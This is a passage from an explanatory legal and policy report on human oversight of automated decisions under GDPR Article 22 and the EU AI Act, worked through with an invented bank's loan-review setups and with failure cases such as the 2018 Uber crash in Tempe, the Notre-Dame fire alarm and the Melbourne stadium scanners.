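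Loans count as significant decisions under the rules, but California's privacy statute exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, which would include much of an ordinary bank's consumer loan data. The California definition is therefore more useful to the invented bank as a standard for good review than as a likely source of legal duties. A separate California law of September 2026 concerns firing decisions that rest on AI alone, so it would matter to the bank only as an employer.

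### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would list the cases in which an organisation may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting with the person's right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a bank with a credit officer would no longer have to explain why it needs automation.

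PPC Land notes that the amendments still need legislative approval, which could take years. The EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion on the wider package on 10 February 2026, according to *Brillen Rottler*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The present Article 22 applies unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a change. Even if the proposal passes, it keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the bank would still have to determine whether its officer's involvement is real.

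### A checklist for one decision

The tests overlap enough for an organisation to work through them in a single order.

1. Name the decision and the organisation that makes it. Treat a score as a possible decision in its own right if someone else draws strongly on it.
2. Check whether the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. If it doesn't, Article 22 doesn't apply.
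3. Check whether a person considered this case before the decision took effect. An audit or a right of appeal doesn't count at this step.
4. Check whether that person could have replaced the result with a different one.
5. Check whether they understood the output and had the other relevant information, with enough time to use both.
6. Look for evidence that they weighed the case instead of routinely applying the output.
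7. If the answer to any of steps 3 to 6 is no, treat the decision as automated. In the EU, find an exception and provide the safeguards. In the UK, provide the safeguards and check the limits on sensitive data. In California, check the duties to give notice and offer an opt-out.

The first two steps rest on the text of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment. Steps 3 to 6 draw on regulators' guidance and national rulings, so a court could weigh them differently. None of the tests sets a minimum review time. The time element in step 5 is inferred from the requirement to consider relevant data, since an officer can hardly do that without time to read it.

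The table shows the results for refusals at the invented bank under the EU's Article 22.

| Setup | Likely result | Settled or inference |
|---|---|---|
| A | Automated | Inference |
| B, officer routinely follows the score | Automated | The principle is well supported; its application to this officer is inference |
| B, officer weighs the score with other facts | Not solely automated | Same |
| C | Unclear | Inference |
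| D, officer never opens the case | Automated | Strong inference |
| D, officer reviews the case in time | Same as Setup B | Inference |
| E | Automated | Settled |

Setup E is the easiest to classify. The system refuses the applicant at once, before anyone looks at the case, which matches the GDPR's own example. The weekly audit comes too late to make the refusal a human decision. Applicants are entitled to request human intervention, so the bank would also need someone who can reopen individual cases.

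In Setup A, the officer fails step 4 because they can stop a refusal but can't approve the loan instead. The bank could fix this without redesigning the system by sending every stopped case to a colleague who can decide it afresh. Those cases would then get a human decision. It would still be doubtful whether the released cases had one, although an officer who studies each file and can refer it to that colleague has a much better claim to have taken part in the decision.

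Setup D can produce both automated and non-automated decisions on the same day. If the officer gets through only 300 of 500 cases, the other 200 are probably automated, because on Helbing's account the mere possibility of intervention doesn't count. The bank should record which cases the officer opened, because a general claim of human review would be false for 40% of these applicants.

The officer in Setup B has full authority, so the result depends on steps 5 and 6. If the screen shows only a score, the officer would also fail the California test, because there is no other information to analyse. Adding the applicant's file would supply that information, but at 57.6 seconds a case, the bank would have to show that the officer actually reads it. The Uber ruling suggests that a court wouldn't accept the bank's claim without evidence.

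Setup C has the highest formal class, but its legal result is the least certain. The officer's answers influence every decision, but the system makes the final choice, and the officer may not see the result before the applicant does. A court could decide that the officer took part in the decision, or treat the officer as a source of data, like a clerk who types in an applicant's income. On a strict reading, the officer would also fail the California test, which requires the reviewer to analyse the output. The bank could remove most of the doubt by adding a final step in which the officer sees the proposed decision, has time to consider it and can change it.

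## Checking the human oversight duties for high-risk AI systems

A bank whose officer properly weighs every application can stay outside Article 22 and still have duties under the AI Act. The Act's oversight duties depend on what a system is for, not on how much a person contributes to each decision. They apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for the uses that Annex III lists, such as recruitment, migration control and assessing creditworthiness, and AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The invented bank's system assesses creditworthiness, so it is high-risk in all five setups.

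### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, which in the example is the software company. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Giving one officer 500 files a day is arguably foreseeable, since banks buy such systems partly to save staff time.

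The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the software company could build a screen that shows the factors behind each score and state in its instructions how many cases one officer can review in a day.

The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the reviewer to:

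- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

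The reviewer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a low-stakes system may need less. Article 14 doesn't oblige the reviewer to use them. It also doesn't generally require a person to look at every output, and it sets no minimum review time.

It isn't clear whether Setup A gives the officer enough power. Article 14 joins its options with "or", so the software company could argue that being able to disregard the output is enough. Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring can't be "effective", because the human has no influence on the outcome. The purpose of Article 14 supports them, at least for wrongful refusals, because the officer can stop these but can't turn them into loans.

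The Act treats automation bias as a particular concern when a system gives information or recommendations to a person who then decides, as in Setup B. But it only requires that the reviewer be able to remain aware of the bias. A warning on the login screen would count towards this requirement even if it didn't help the officer catch more errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open problem to define when reviewers recognise the bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough.

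### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people are gates in Baum and Laux's terms, although the rest of Article 14 describes a switch.

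The word "separately" affects how many errors the rule catches. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, one false match gets through. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, ten get through. The rule also increases the number of true matches lost. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of the true matches by mistake, the deployer loses 19% of them.

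The rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A small border post may have no second trained reviewer at night, but a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main oversight duty is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define support, which could reasonably include time, a colleague to consult and cover for absences.

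The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, but they must still meet the requirements for choosing reviewers.

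Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the bank can decide how many officers to employ unless the instructions limit its choice. If the instructions required five minutes per case, one officer could review 96 cases in an eight-hour day, and the bank would need six officers for its 500 daily cases. But such a requirement would make the software more expensive to use than a competitor's, so the software company has a commercial reason to leave it out.

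### Applying the duties to Setup B

The table applies the main duties to Setup B, which has one officer and 57.6 seconds per case. The duties come from the Act, but the assessments in the last column are inferences.

| Duty | Who must do it | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it | Provider | Doubtful if the officer sees only a score |
| Identify suitable oversight measures, and build them in or specify them for the deployer | Provider | Incomplete if the instructions ignore workload |
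| Enable the reviewer to understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Provider | The officer needs to know where the 5% of errors tend to occur |
| Enable the reviewer to remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Possible through warnings and training, even at this pace |
| Enable the reviewer to interpret the output | Provider | Difficult without the factors behind the score |
| Enable the reviewer to override the output | Provider | Met |
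| Enable the reviewer to stop the system safely | Provider | Depends on whether the officer has a stop function |
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority | Deployer | One well-qualified officer can be enough |
| Give those people the necessary support | Deployer | Probably not met |
| Monitor the system | Deployer | Met if the bank follows its financial governance rules |
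| Keep logs for at least six months | Deployer | Easy to meet |
| Tell applicants that the bank uses the system | Deployer | Easy to meet |

Setup B gives the officer enough power but not enough time. If reading a file properly takes three minutes, the officer can read 160 of the day's 500 files and has to guess or follow the score for the other 340. Because there is only one officer, a week's holiday leaves 2,500 applications waiting. To clear them over the next 20 working days, the officer has to decide 625 cases a day, which leaves about 46 seconds for each.

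Nothing in the Act makes 57.6 seconds unlawful in itself. An authority could argue that the bank did not give the officer the necessary support, or that the software company did not design for a foreseeable workload. The company would reply that the bank chose the workload, and the bank would reply that it followed instructions that set no limit. Until a court or a standard settles what "support" includes, an authority might struggle to show that either broke the law.

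The provider may also lack information that the officer needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers. They found that providers building on another company's general-purpose model can have trouble getting the technical information they need to show compliance. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully, because neither it nor its supplier knows the model's limits.

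### When the duties apply and who will define them

The duties for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The Omnibus left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

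The new dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed making them depend on whether the standards were ready, but the law firm Paul Weiss reports that the final agreement dropped that condition.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A separate rule covers systems for public authorities. If the bank introduces Setup B in November 2027 and never redesigns it, these duties may never apply to it, which would give the bank a reason not to replace a poor screen. Article 22 would still apply.

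Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, will determine much of what "effective" means in practice. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management systems under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2 December 2026). Following it creates no presumption that a provider complies with Article 14.

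The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, became a public draft in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. DIN's contents list for the draft includes reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias and situations where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Judging by their names, all three are forms of supervision rather than approval of each output, which fits Baum and Laux's view of Article 14 as a switch requirement.

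The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to address the transparency of the organisations that develop these standards. The request matters for oversight because a technical committee, rather than a parliament, may decide what counts as an overloaded reviewer.

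Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission put draft guidelines on high-risk classification out for consultation until 23 June 2026, but they cover which systems are high-risk, not how to carry out Article 14. Under Article 6(3), some Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk class. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the draft, adding a person who can't in fact overturn the output doesn't qualify a system for this exemption. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14 that providers can use while they wait for the standard.

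### A Californian rule for refusals only

Some American rules require less oversight of the system and more of the individual decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to assess whether a treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and they must consider the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

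In Baum and Laux's terms, this makes the physician a gate, but only for unfavourable decisions. SB 1120 also specifies what the reviewer must look at, which Article 14 leaves open. A similar rule for lending would suit the invented bank's applicants fairly well. If 3,000 of the month's 10,000 applications score below the threshold, the officer would have 192 seconds for each instead of 57.6. The rule might suit the bank less well, because nobody would check the loans the system wrongly approved.

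### Whether the law should favour more questions or better supervision

Chiodo and colleagues object that current law focuses on what the human does at the end of the process and gives developers no alternative to aim for. They want guidance to describe setups by the classes in their scheme and to favour involved interaction. Their main argument is that oversight is legally meant to protect people's rights, but a reviewer who sees only the final output may be unable to tell whether the system relied on religion or race, and that asking questions during the process could reveal this.

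Setup C may fail Article 14's override requirement, which Setup B meets, unless the officer can reverse the system's final choice. A bank that followed the proposed guidance could therefore move to a higher class and become less compliant. The guidance could avoid this by requiring a final override as well as the questions, but the officer would need time for both.

A developer could also easily satisfy a rule that favours more questions without adding much oversight. They could add several questions that rarely change the outcome and claim a higher class for the product. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn that people can mistake a large number of interactions for meaningful ones.

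Baum and Laux prefer to judge reviewers by their readiness rather than by their number of contributions. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and intervene, and who is in a position to do so to reduce risks substantially. This definition includes a well-prepared person in the switch role but excludes someone who approves everything unread.

The invented bank's officer, for example, left fewer wrong decisions uncorrected when reviewing only the 2,000 applications closest to the threshold than when reviewing all 10,000. The officer would also have 288 seconds per case. But the other 8,000 applicants would get no human review, and 200 of them would get a wrong decision. Refusals among the 8,000 would also probably count as solely automated under Article 22, so the arrangement that serves Article 14 better could create a new problem under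 data protection law.

Baum and Laux argue that the two laws differ because Article 22 concerns whether a human was present and Article 14 concerns whether the human was effective. The wording supports this, but regulators already interpret Article 22 as requiring more than presence, so the laws may differ less in practice. Baum and Laux also concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", which makes their own standard hard to apply.

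### Who should have to deal with automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. They argue that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Providers have to make awareness of the bias possible, which is a weaker duty than removing design features that encourage overreliance. Deployers control much of the context, such as workload and what happens to staff who override the system too often, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

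The deployer's duty to provide training and support partly addresses overreliance, since an authority could read both as covering it. But the bank could train its officer well on automation bias and still assign them 500 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

The draft standard partly addresses this. It has one heading for testing for automation bias, as distinct from awareness of it, and another for measures that the deployer carries out. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as primarily for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It could still affect the bank indirectly if it led the software company to include workload limits and other conditions in its instructions.

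### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green doubts that laws should rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human input. He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they can't.

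Green also objects that such policies do harm even when everyone follows them. A government can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, so the policy makes the algorithm look legitimate without fixing it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score whose method the vendor kept secret, partly because the judges kept their discretion over the sentence. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who had the final say.

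Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas under a simple mandate the agency appoints a reviewer and critics have to show that the review fails.

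Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it already requires effective oversight, not just a human presence. This answers Green only if someone checks that the oversight is effective. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can see that a deployer appointed and trained someone, but can't easily see whether that person would catch an error.

Crootof and colleagues' list of jobs supports another reply, that a person who corrects few errors may still slow a process down, explain a decision or listen to the person affected. That may be a good reason to keep human judges, but it doesn't help much with a law that requires oversight in order to reduce risks.

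Michigan's fraud findings also suggest some caution, because the ones a person had reviewed were wrong much less often than the rest. If reviewers caused even part of that difference, removing a review mandate before replacing it could hurt people. Green's proposal doesn't require this, because an agency with no evidence that its review works would have to do without the algorithm rather than drop the review.

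One practical objection is that proof may be hard to obtain, because a trial with fresh reviewers and light workloads may not predict what happens in a busy office a year later. A strict rule could also keep out a system that makes fewer errors than the officials it would replace, even though nobody had to prove those officials were accurate. Green can reasonably answer that an agency shouldn't present human oversight as a safeguard if it can't test whether the oversight works.

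In Bauer's theoretical model, the provider substitutes for direct proof by promising to pay the client if its human backup fails. The promised payment has to be larger than the loss, because the client can't always prove the failure. A client who stands to lose 100,000 euros and could prove the failure half of the time would need a promise of 200,000 euros to break even on average. Courts that limit such clauses to the actual loss wouldn't enforce that promise, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to allow more. The promise also wouldn't protect an applicant whom the client wrongly refused.

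EU law already contains a weaker version of Green's idea. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. The bank could comply by writing that a trained officer reviews every application, but Green would also want to know how many wrong refusals that officer catches.

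## Finding which part of a setup failed

Suppose the invented bank's officer confirms a wrong refusal. The bank will probably record this as the officer's mistake, and that may be right. But the system had already made a mistake, the bank had allowed 57.6 seconds for the case, and the screen may not have shown the fact that mattered. If the bank investigates only the officer, these other problems will remain for the next applicant.

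Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways a setup can fail into five categories and order the categories by how much each involves people, from software faults to pressure from society at large.

| Category | Ways it can happen | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs | The system treats a ski instructor's summer as unemployment |
| Workflow | Too little time to react, too little power, late notification | The officer has 500 files a day |
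| Interface | Incomprehensible or incomplete outputs, poor training | The screen shows a score without reasons |
| Human | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The officer doubts a refusal but doesn't want to argue with a manager |
| Outside pressures | Unreasonable laws, political pressure, too few resources | A new rule gives the bank one day to answer each applicant |

They believe these categories cover most failures, though they don't claim to list every way each can happen. They think a team that ignores a whole category will probably run into trouble, but missing a single entry may cause problems only in some contexts.

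### Where the categories come from

Between 2020 and 2022, one of the paper's researchers sat on the ethics board of a programme for AI start-ups. The researcher advised more than 25 start-ups and held longer workshops with three other companies. The participants, many of them engineers or computer scientists, understood technical faults well but were less sure about problems involving users. The researcher several times heard some version of "This problem would be human error, and not a problem in our technology".

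The four non-technical categories split that single label into more specific ones. For example, a discussion of the colour and lettering of warning messages helped form the interface category, and one about how contracts divide liability between software companies and their customers helped form the outside pressures category. Chiodo and colleagues then compared the list with published research and found many of the same failures reported there.

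This is reasonable evidence that developers overlook certain problems and that "human error" is too broad a label, but it doesn't show how often each kind of failure happens. The consultations were about how people who build AI products think about failure, and the paper doesn't report how many start-ups raised each problem. A sample of actual accidents, or interviews with reviewers, might have produced a different list.

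The boundaries between the categories are also partly a matter of choice. Chiodo and colleagues call their division pragmatic and note that a 2024 review by Sterz and colleagues uses only three categories: technical design, the human and the environment. The five categories are therefore most useful as a checklist.

### A procedure for investigating a failure

The checklist doesn't come with instructions, but an investigator could use it as follows.

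1. Name the harmful output and the last moment at which someone could have prevented it.
2. Build a timeline from logs, recordings and other records made at the time. Interview people afterwards and compare their accounts with it.
3. For each moment, write down what the system had registered, what the reviewer knew and what the reviewer could still do.
4. Go through all five categories. In each, look for a change that would have prevented the harm or made it less severe.
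5. Find out whether other reviewers in the same position do the same thing.
6. Call the failure "human error" only if the reviewer had the information, time, power and support to do better. Even then, report any other changes that would have prevented the harm.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight help with the last step. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise them, the person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. A reviewer has little control over how much power they get, and can't understand the system well enough if the provider withholds the necessary information.

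Several categories will often seem plausible at once, but each would produce a different pattern, which the bank can check without asking anyone to admit fault. If workload is the main problem, the officer should miss more errors on busy days than on quiet ones. If the screen is the problem, the missed errors should cluster in cases where the decisive fact was in the file but not on the screen. If the officer is the problem, a colleague with the same screen and the same 57.6 seconds should do noticeably better on a sample of the same files.

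### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was developing hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the crash in detail.

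| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 | Changed the classification to "other" | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Changed the classification to "bicycle" | Looked down |
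| 1.5 | Changed it to "other" and planned to steer around the object | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Changed it to "bicycle", recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Steered left |

The driver could have braked or steered at any point, and either would have switched the system off immediately. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

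The automated system had clearly failed. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that each would either stay still or travel along the next lane. The software also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its drivers to watch for them and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely.

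Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

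Uber had also weakened the workflow before the crash. It originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber therefore had reason to expect that a driver might look at a phone.

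When the system recognised an emergency, Uber had it hold back hard braking for one second because the company worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the driver to act during that second, but the interface did not warn her that it had begun. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact might not have been enough, though. The driver looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. If she had responded to the alert equally fast, she would have started steering about 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's disabled system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before impact, according to the simulation, which would have given her a much better chance.

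The driver's conduct was still a significant factor. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no interaction, which shows why the timeline should not depend on interviews.

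Chiodo and colleagues include fatigue among the human failures in this case, noting that the driver had gone 19 minutes with nothing to do. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. She had been on the road for only about 45 minutes and had had time to sleep for seven hours beforehand. Having nothing to do for 19 minutes could make someone inattentive without making them tired. The distinction matters because shorter shifts might help a tired driver but would do little to stop one from watching television.

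There were outside failures too. Arizona had no process for approving tests like Uber's, and federal safety reports were voluntary. The NTSB also criticised the safety culture at Uber, whose test division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Chiodo and colleagues list poor safety culture under outside pressures, but count it as a workflow failure when they sum up the crash. The workflow category seems more accurate, since a company controls its own safety culture.

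The pedestrian's conduct doesn't clearly fit a category either. The NTSB counted her crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there, which weakens the case for calling her crossing an unexpected input to the machine.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. An investigation can therefore examine every category and still identify the human's failure as the main cause. But attentive driving, better software or Volvo's emergency braking could each have prevented the crash alone, so "human error" is an incomplete explanation. Criminal and civil liability nevertheless fell on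 the driver, according to Chiodo and colleagues.

### Whether this was trivial monitoring

Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber setup as trivial monitoring because the driver could take over but couldn't otherwise change the software's decisions. This classification holds if the process under examination is the software's driving. Taking the wheel then counts as an emergency stop, and their definition of a real query excludes emergency stops.

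But the car keeps moving after the software disengages. If the output is the car's path, then braking, steering left and doing nothing produce different outputs, so the driver faced a real query. Taking over also didn't have to end the automated trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control after the system warned that it was disengaging, then switched it back on about ten seconds later.

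For an accident investigation, the car's path is the better choice of output, because it determined whether the car hit the pedestrian. But this choice makes the setup an involved interaction, the highest class, because the driver could brake or steer at any moment and the trip therefore contained many real queries. That classification is awkward, since the driver had gone 19 minutes without having to do anything.

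Baum and Laux's term, a synchronous switch, describes her position better. She could change what the car did before it hit anyone, but the car would continue without her. The label matters because "trivial monitoring" suggests that she had too little power, when she had enough to prevent this crash. The setup lacked a timely warning and a way to detect that its driver wasn't watching the road.

### The fire alarm at Notre-Dame

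At 6:18 p.m. on 15 April 2019, a fire warning appeared on a control panel at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The employee on duty radioed a church guard, who checked the wrong building and found nothing. Nobody called the fire brigade until 6:48 p.m., by which time the fire in the cathedral's attic was out of control.

Chiodo and colleagues say the panel showed only the word "fire", with no precise location. A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that the panel also displayed a zone, "Attic Nave Sacristy", a long detector code and a phrase indicating a detector in the attic's wooden framework. This suggests the message was hard to understand rather than incomplete. An investigator who believed the location was missing might recommend adding information, when the employee probably needed a simpler message.

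The workflow made the interface problem worse. It was the employee's third day at the cathedral, and he was working a double shift because his replacement hadn't arrived. The response plan also underestimated how quickly fire would spread through the attic. Chiodo and colleagues add that the employee first tried to reach his manager instead of calling the fire brigade, which they attribute partly to a lack of courage. A new employee might also reasonably have thought he needed permission.

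Accounts differ on how far he was at fault. His employer, the security company Elytis, insists he told the guard the correct location. A cathedral spokesman says staff heard only "Attic Nave Sacristy" over the radio. A recording of the call could settle this, but the confusing panel and the double shift were failures whichever account is right.

Chiodo and colleagues also blame the French practice of avoiding false callouts by not connecting fire alarms directly to the fire brigade. In Baum and Laux's terms, the employee was a gate, because no fire engine would come until someone called. The practice clearly delayed the fire brigade at Notre-Dame, but whether it is unreasonable overall depends on how many false callouts it prevents and what those would cost.

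### The weapons scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground

On 3 April 2025, two men carried guns into an Australian rules football match at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. ACS's *AI scanners not to blame for guns incident says MCG* reports that the stadium had installed AI-based scanning gates from Evolv Technology in 2024. The gates flagged both men, but staff let them in after the required manual check. The Express Tribune's *MCG to beef up security after lapse* (2025) puts the crowd at 82,058 and reports that police found the guns only after the men were asked to leave over their behaviour and refused.

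The stadium's chief executive, Stuart Fox, blamed a breakdown in the manual check, which SEN's *Guns at the footy* (2025) reported as human error. His statement referred to "last night's incident", so he gave this explanation within about a day. At that point the AFL (2025), which organises the matches, was still promising a security review.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that many false alarms may have tired the staff and made them complacent. The University of Melbourne's *Do we need a Martyn's Law for venue security in Australia?* makes the same general argument about scanners. Neither source gives the number of false alarms at the match. As a hypothetical example, if the gates had flagged 5% of the crowd, staff would have had to check about 4,100 people to find two with guns.

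Chiodo and colleagues also report that nobody passed a metal-detecting wand over the men, although the system had flagged them for further checks. Staff skipped this step, which is a different problem from a tired guard missing a gun while using a wand. An investigator would need to know whether staff had enough wands, whether their instructions required using them, and whether supervisors let them skip the step when queues grew. If staff had also skipped it for many other flagged spectators, blaming only the guard who met these two men would make little sense.

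The stadium was right that the scanners had detected something, but the scanners may still be partly at fault. The number of false alarms depends partly on the scanner and its settings, and that number determines how much work the staff have.

False alarms were also part of the design problem in Tempe and Paris. Uber delayed hard braking because of them, and French fire alarms go through a person to avoid false callouts. In all three cases, the organisation relied on a person to tell real emergencies from false ones but gave that person poor conditions for doing it.

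### When there was no reviewer to blame

Michigan's MIDAS system made many of its wrong fraud findings without a human reviewer, so reviewer error can't explain them. They came from failures in the machine and in a workflow that treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for taking people's money.

The unread questionnaires are harder to classify, because the interface category mainly covers what a reviewer sees, not what reaches the accused person. An agency that uses the five categories should therefore also examine what the affected person knew and could do at each point. At the bank, that would include whether an applicant could tell from the refusal letter that the system had misread their income.

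### Which failures threaten which class of setup

Chiodo and colleagues also connect the categories to their three classes of setup. The table gives their reasoning, which they haven't tested by measuring how often each kind of failure occurs.

| Class | Failures they expect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Human failures such as fatigue, automation bias and lack of courage; hidden workflow problems | The person is passive and can only let the process continue or stop it |
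| Endpoint action | Interface failures, cognitive bias, late notification and too little time | Everything depends on one judgment, with no later check |
| Involved interaction | Unclear roles, fatigue, biases that build up, and a machine that adapts to the user in unintended ways | The person and the machine influence each other repeatedly |

For the bank, this suggests first checking whether the officer ever dares to stop a decision in Setup A, what the officer sees in Setup B, and how the officer's answers change over a long day in Setup C. These are sensible places to start, but an investigator who looked only there could easily miss the cause.

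The accidents give the table mixed support. Notre-Dame, which Chiodo and colleagues classify as an endpoint action, had the interface failure they would expect. They put Melbourne in the same class, but explain it mainly by fatigue and complacency, which they associate more with trivial monitoring. The Uber crash fits their description of a passive monitor, though its place in that class is debatable. Notre-Dame and the Uber crash also both involved serious workflow problems, despite their different classes.

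Three accidents chosen as illustrations can't show which failures are typical. A proper test would need a large collection of failures, with one group identifying the causes and another independently classifying the setups. It would also need a count of the setups of each class in use, because if most organisations use endpoint actions, most recorded failures will involve them, even if that class is the safest.

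## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

When the bank's officer confirms a wrong refusal, the log records the click but not the reason for it. The officer may have trusted the score over a payslip that contradicted it, or may never have opened the payslip. The officer might also be in a hurry, be afraid of a manager, or no longer know how to judge an application without the system. The bank would need a different remedy for each of these causes, though people often call them all automation bias.

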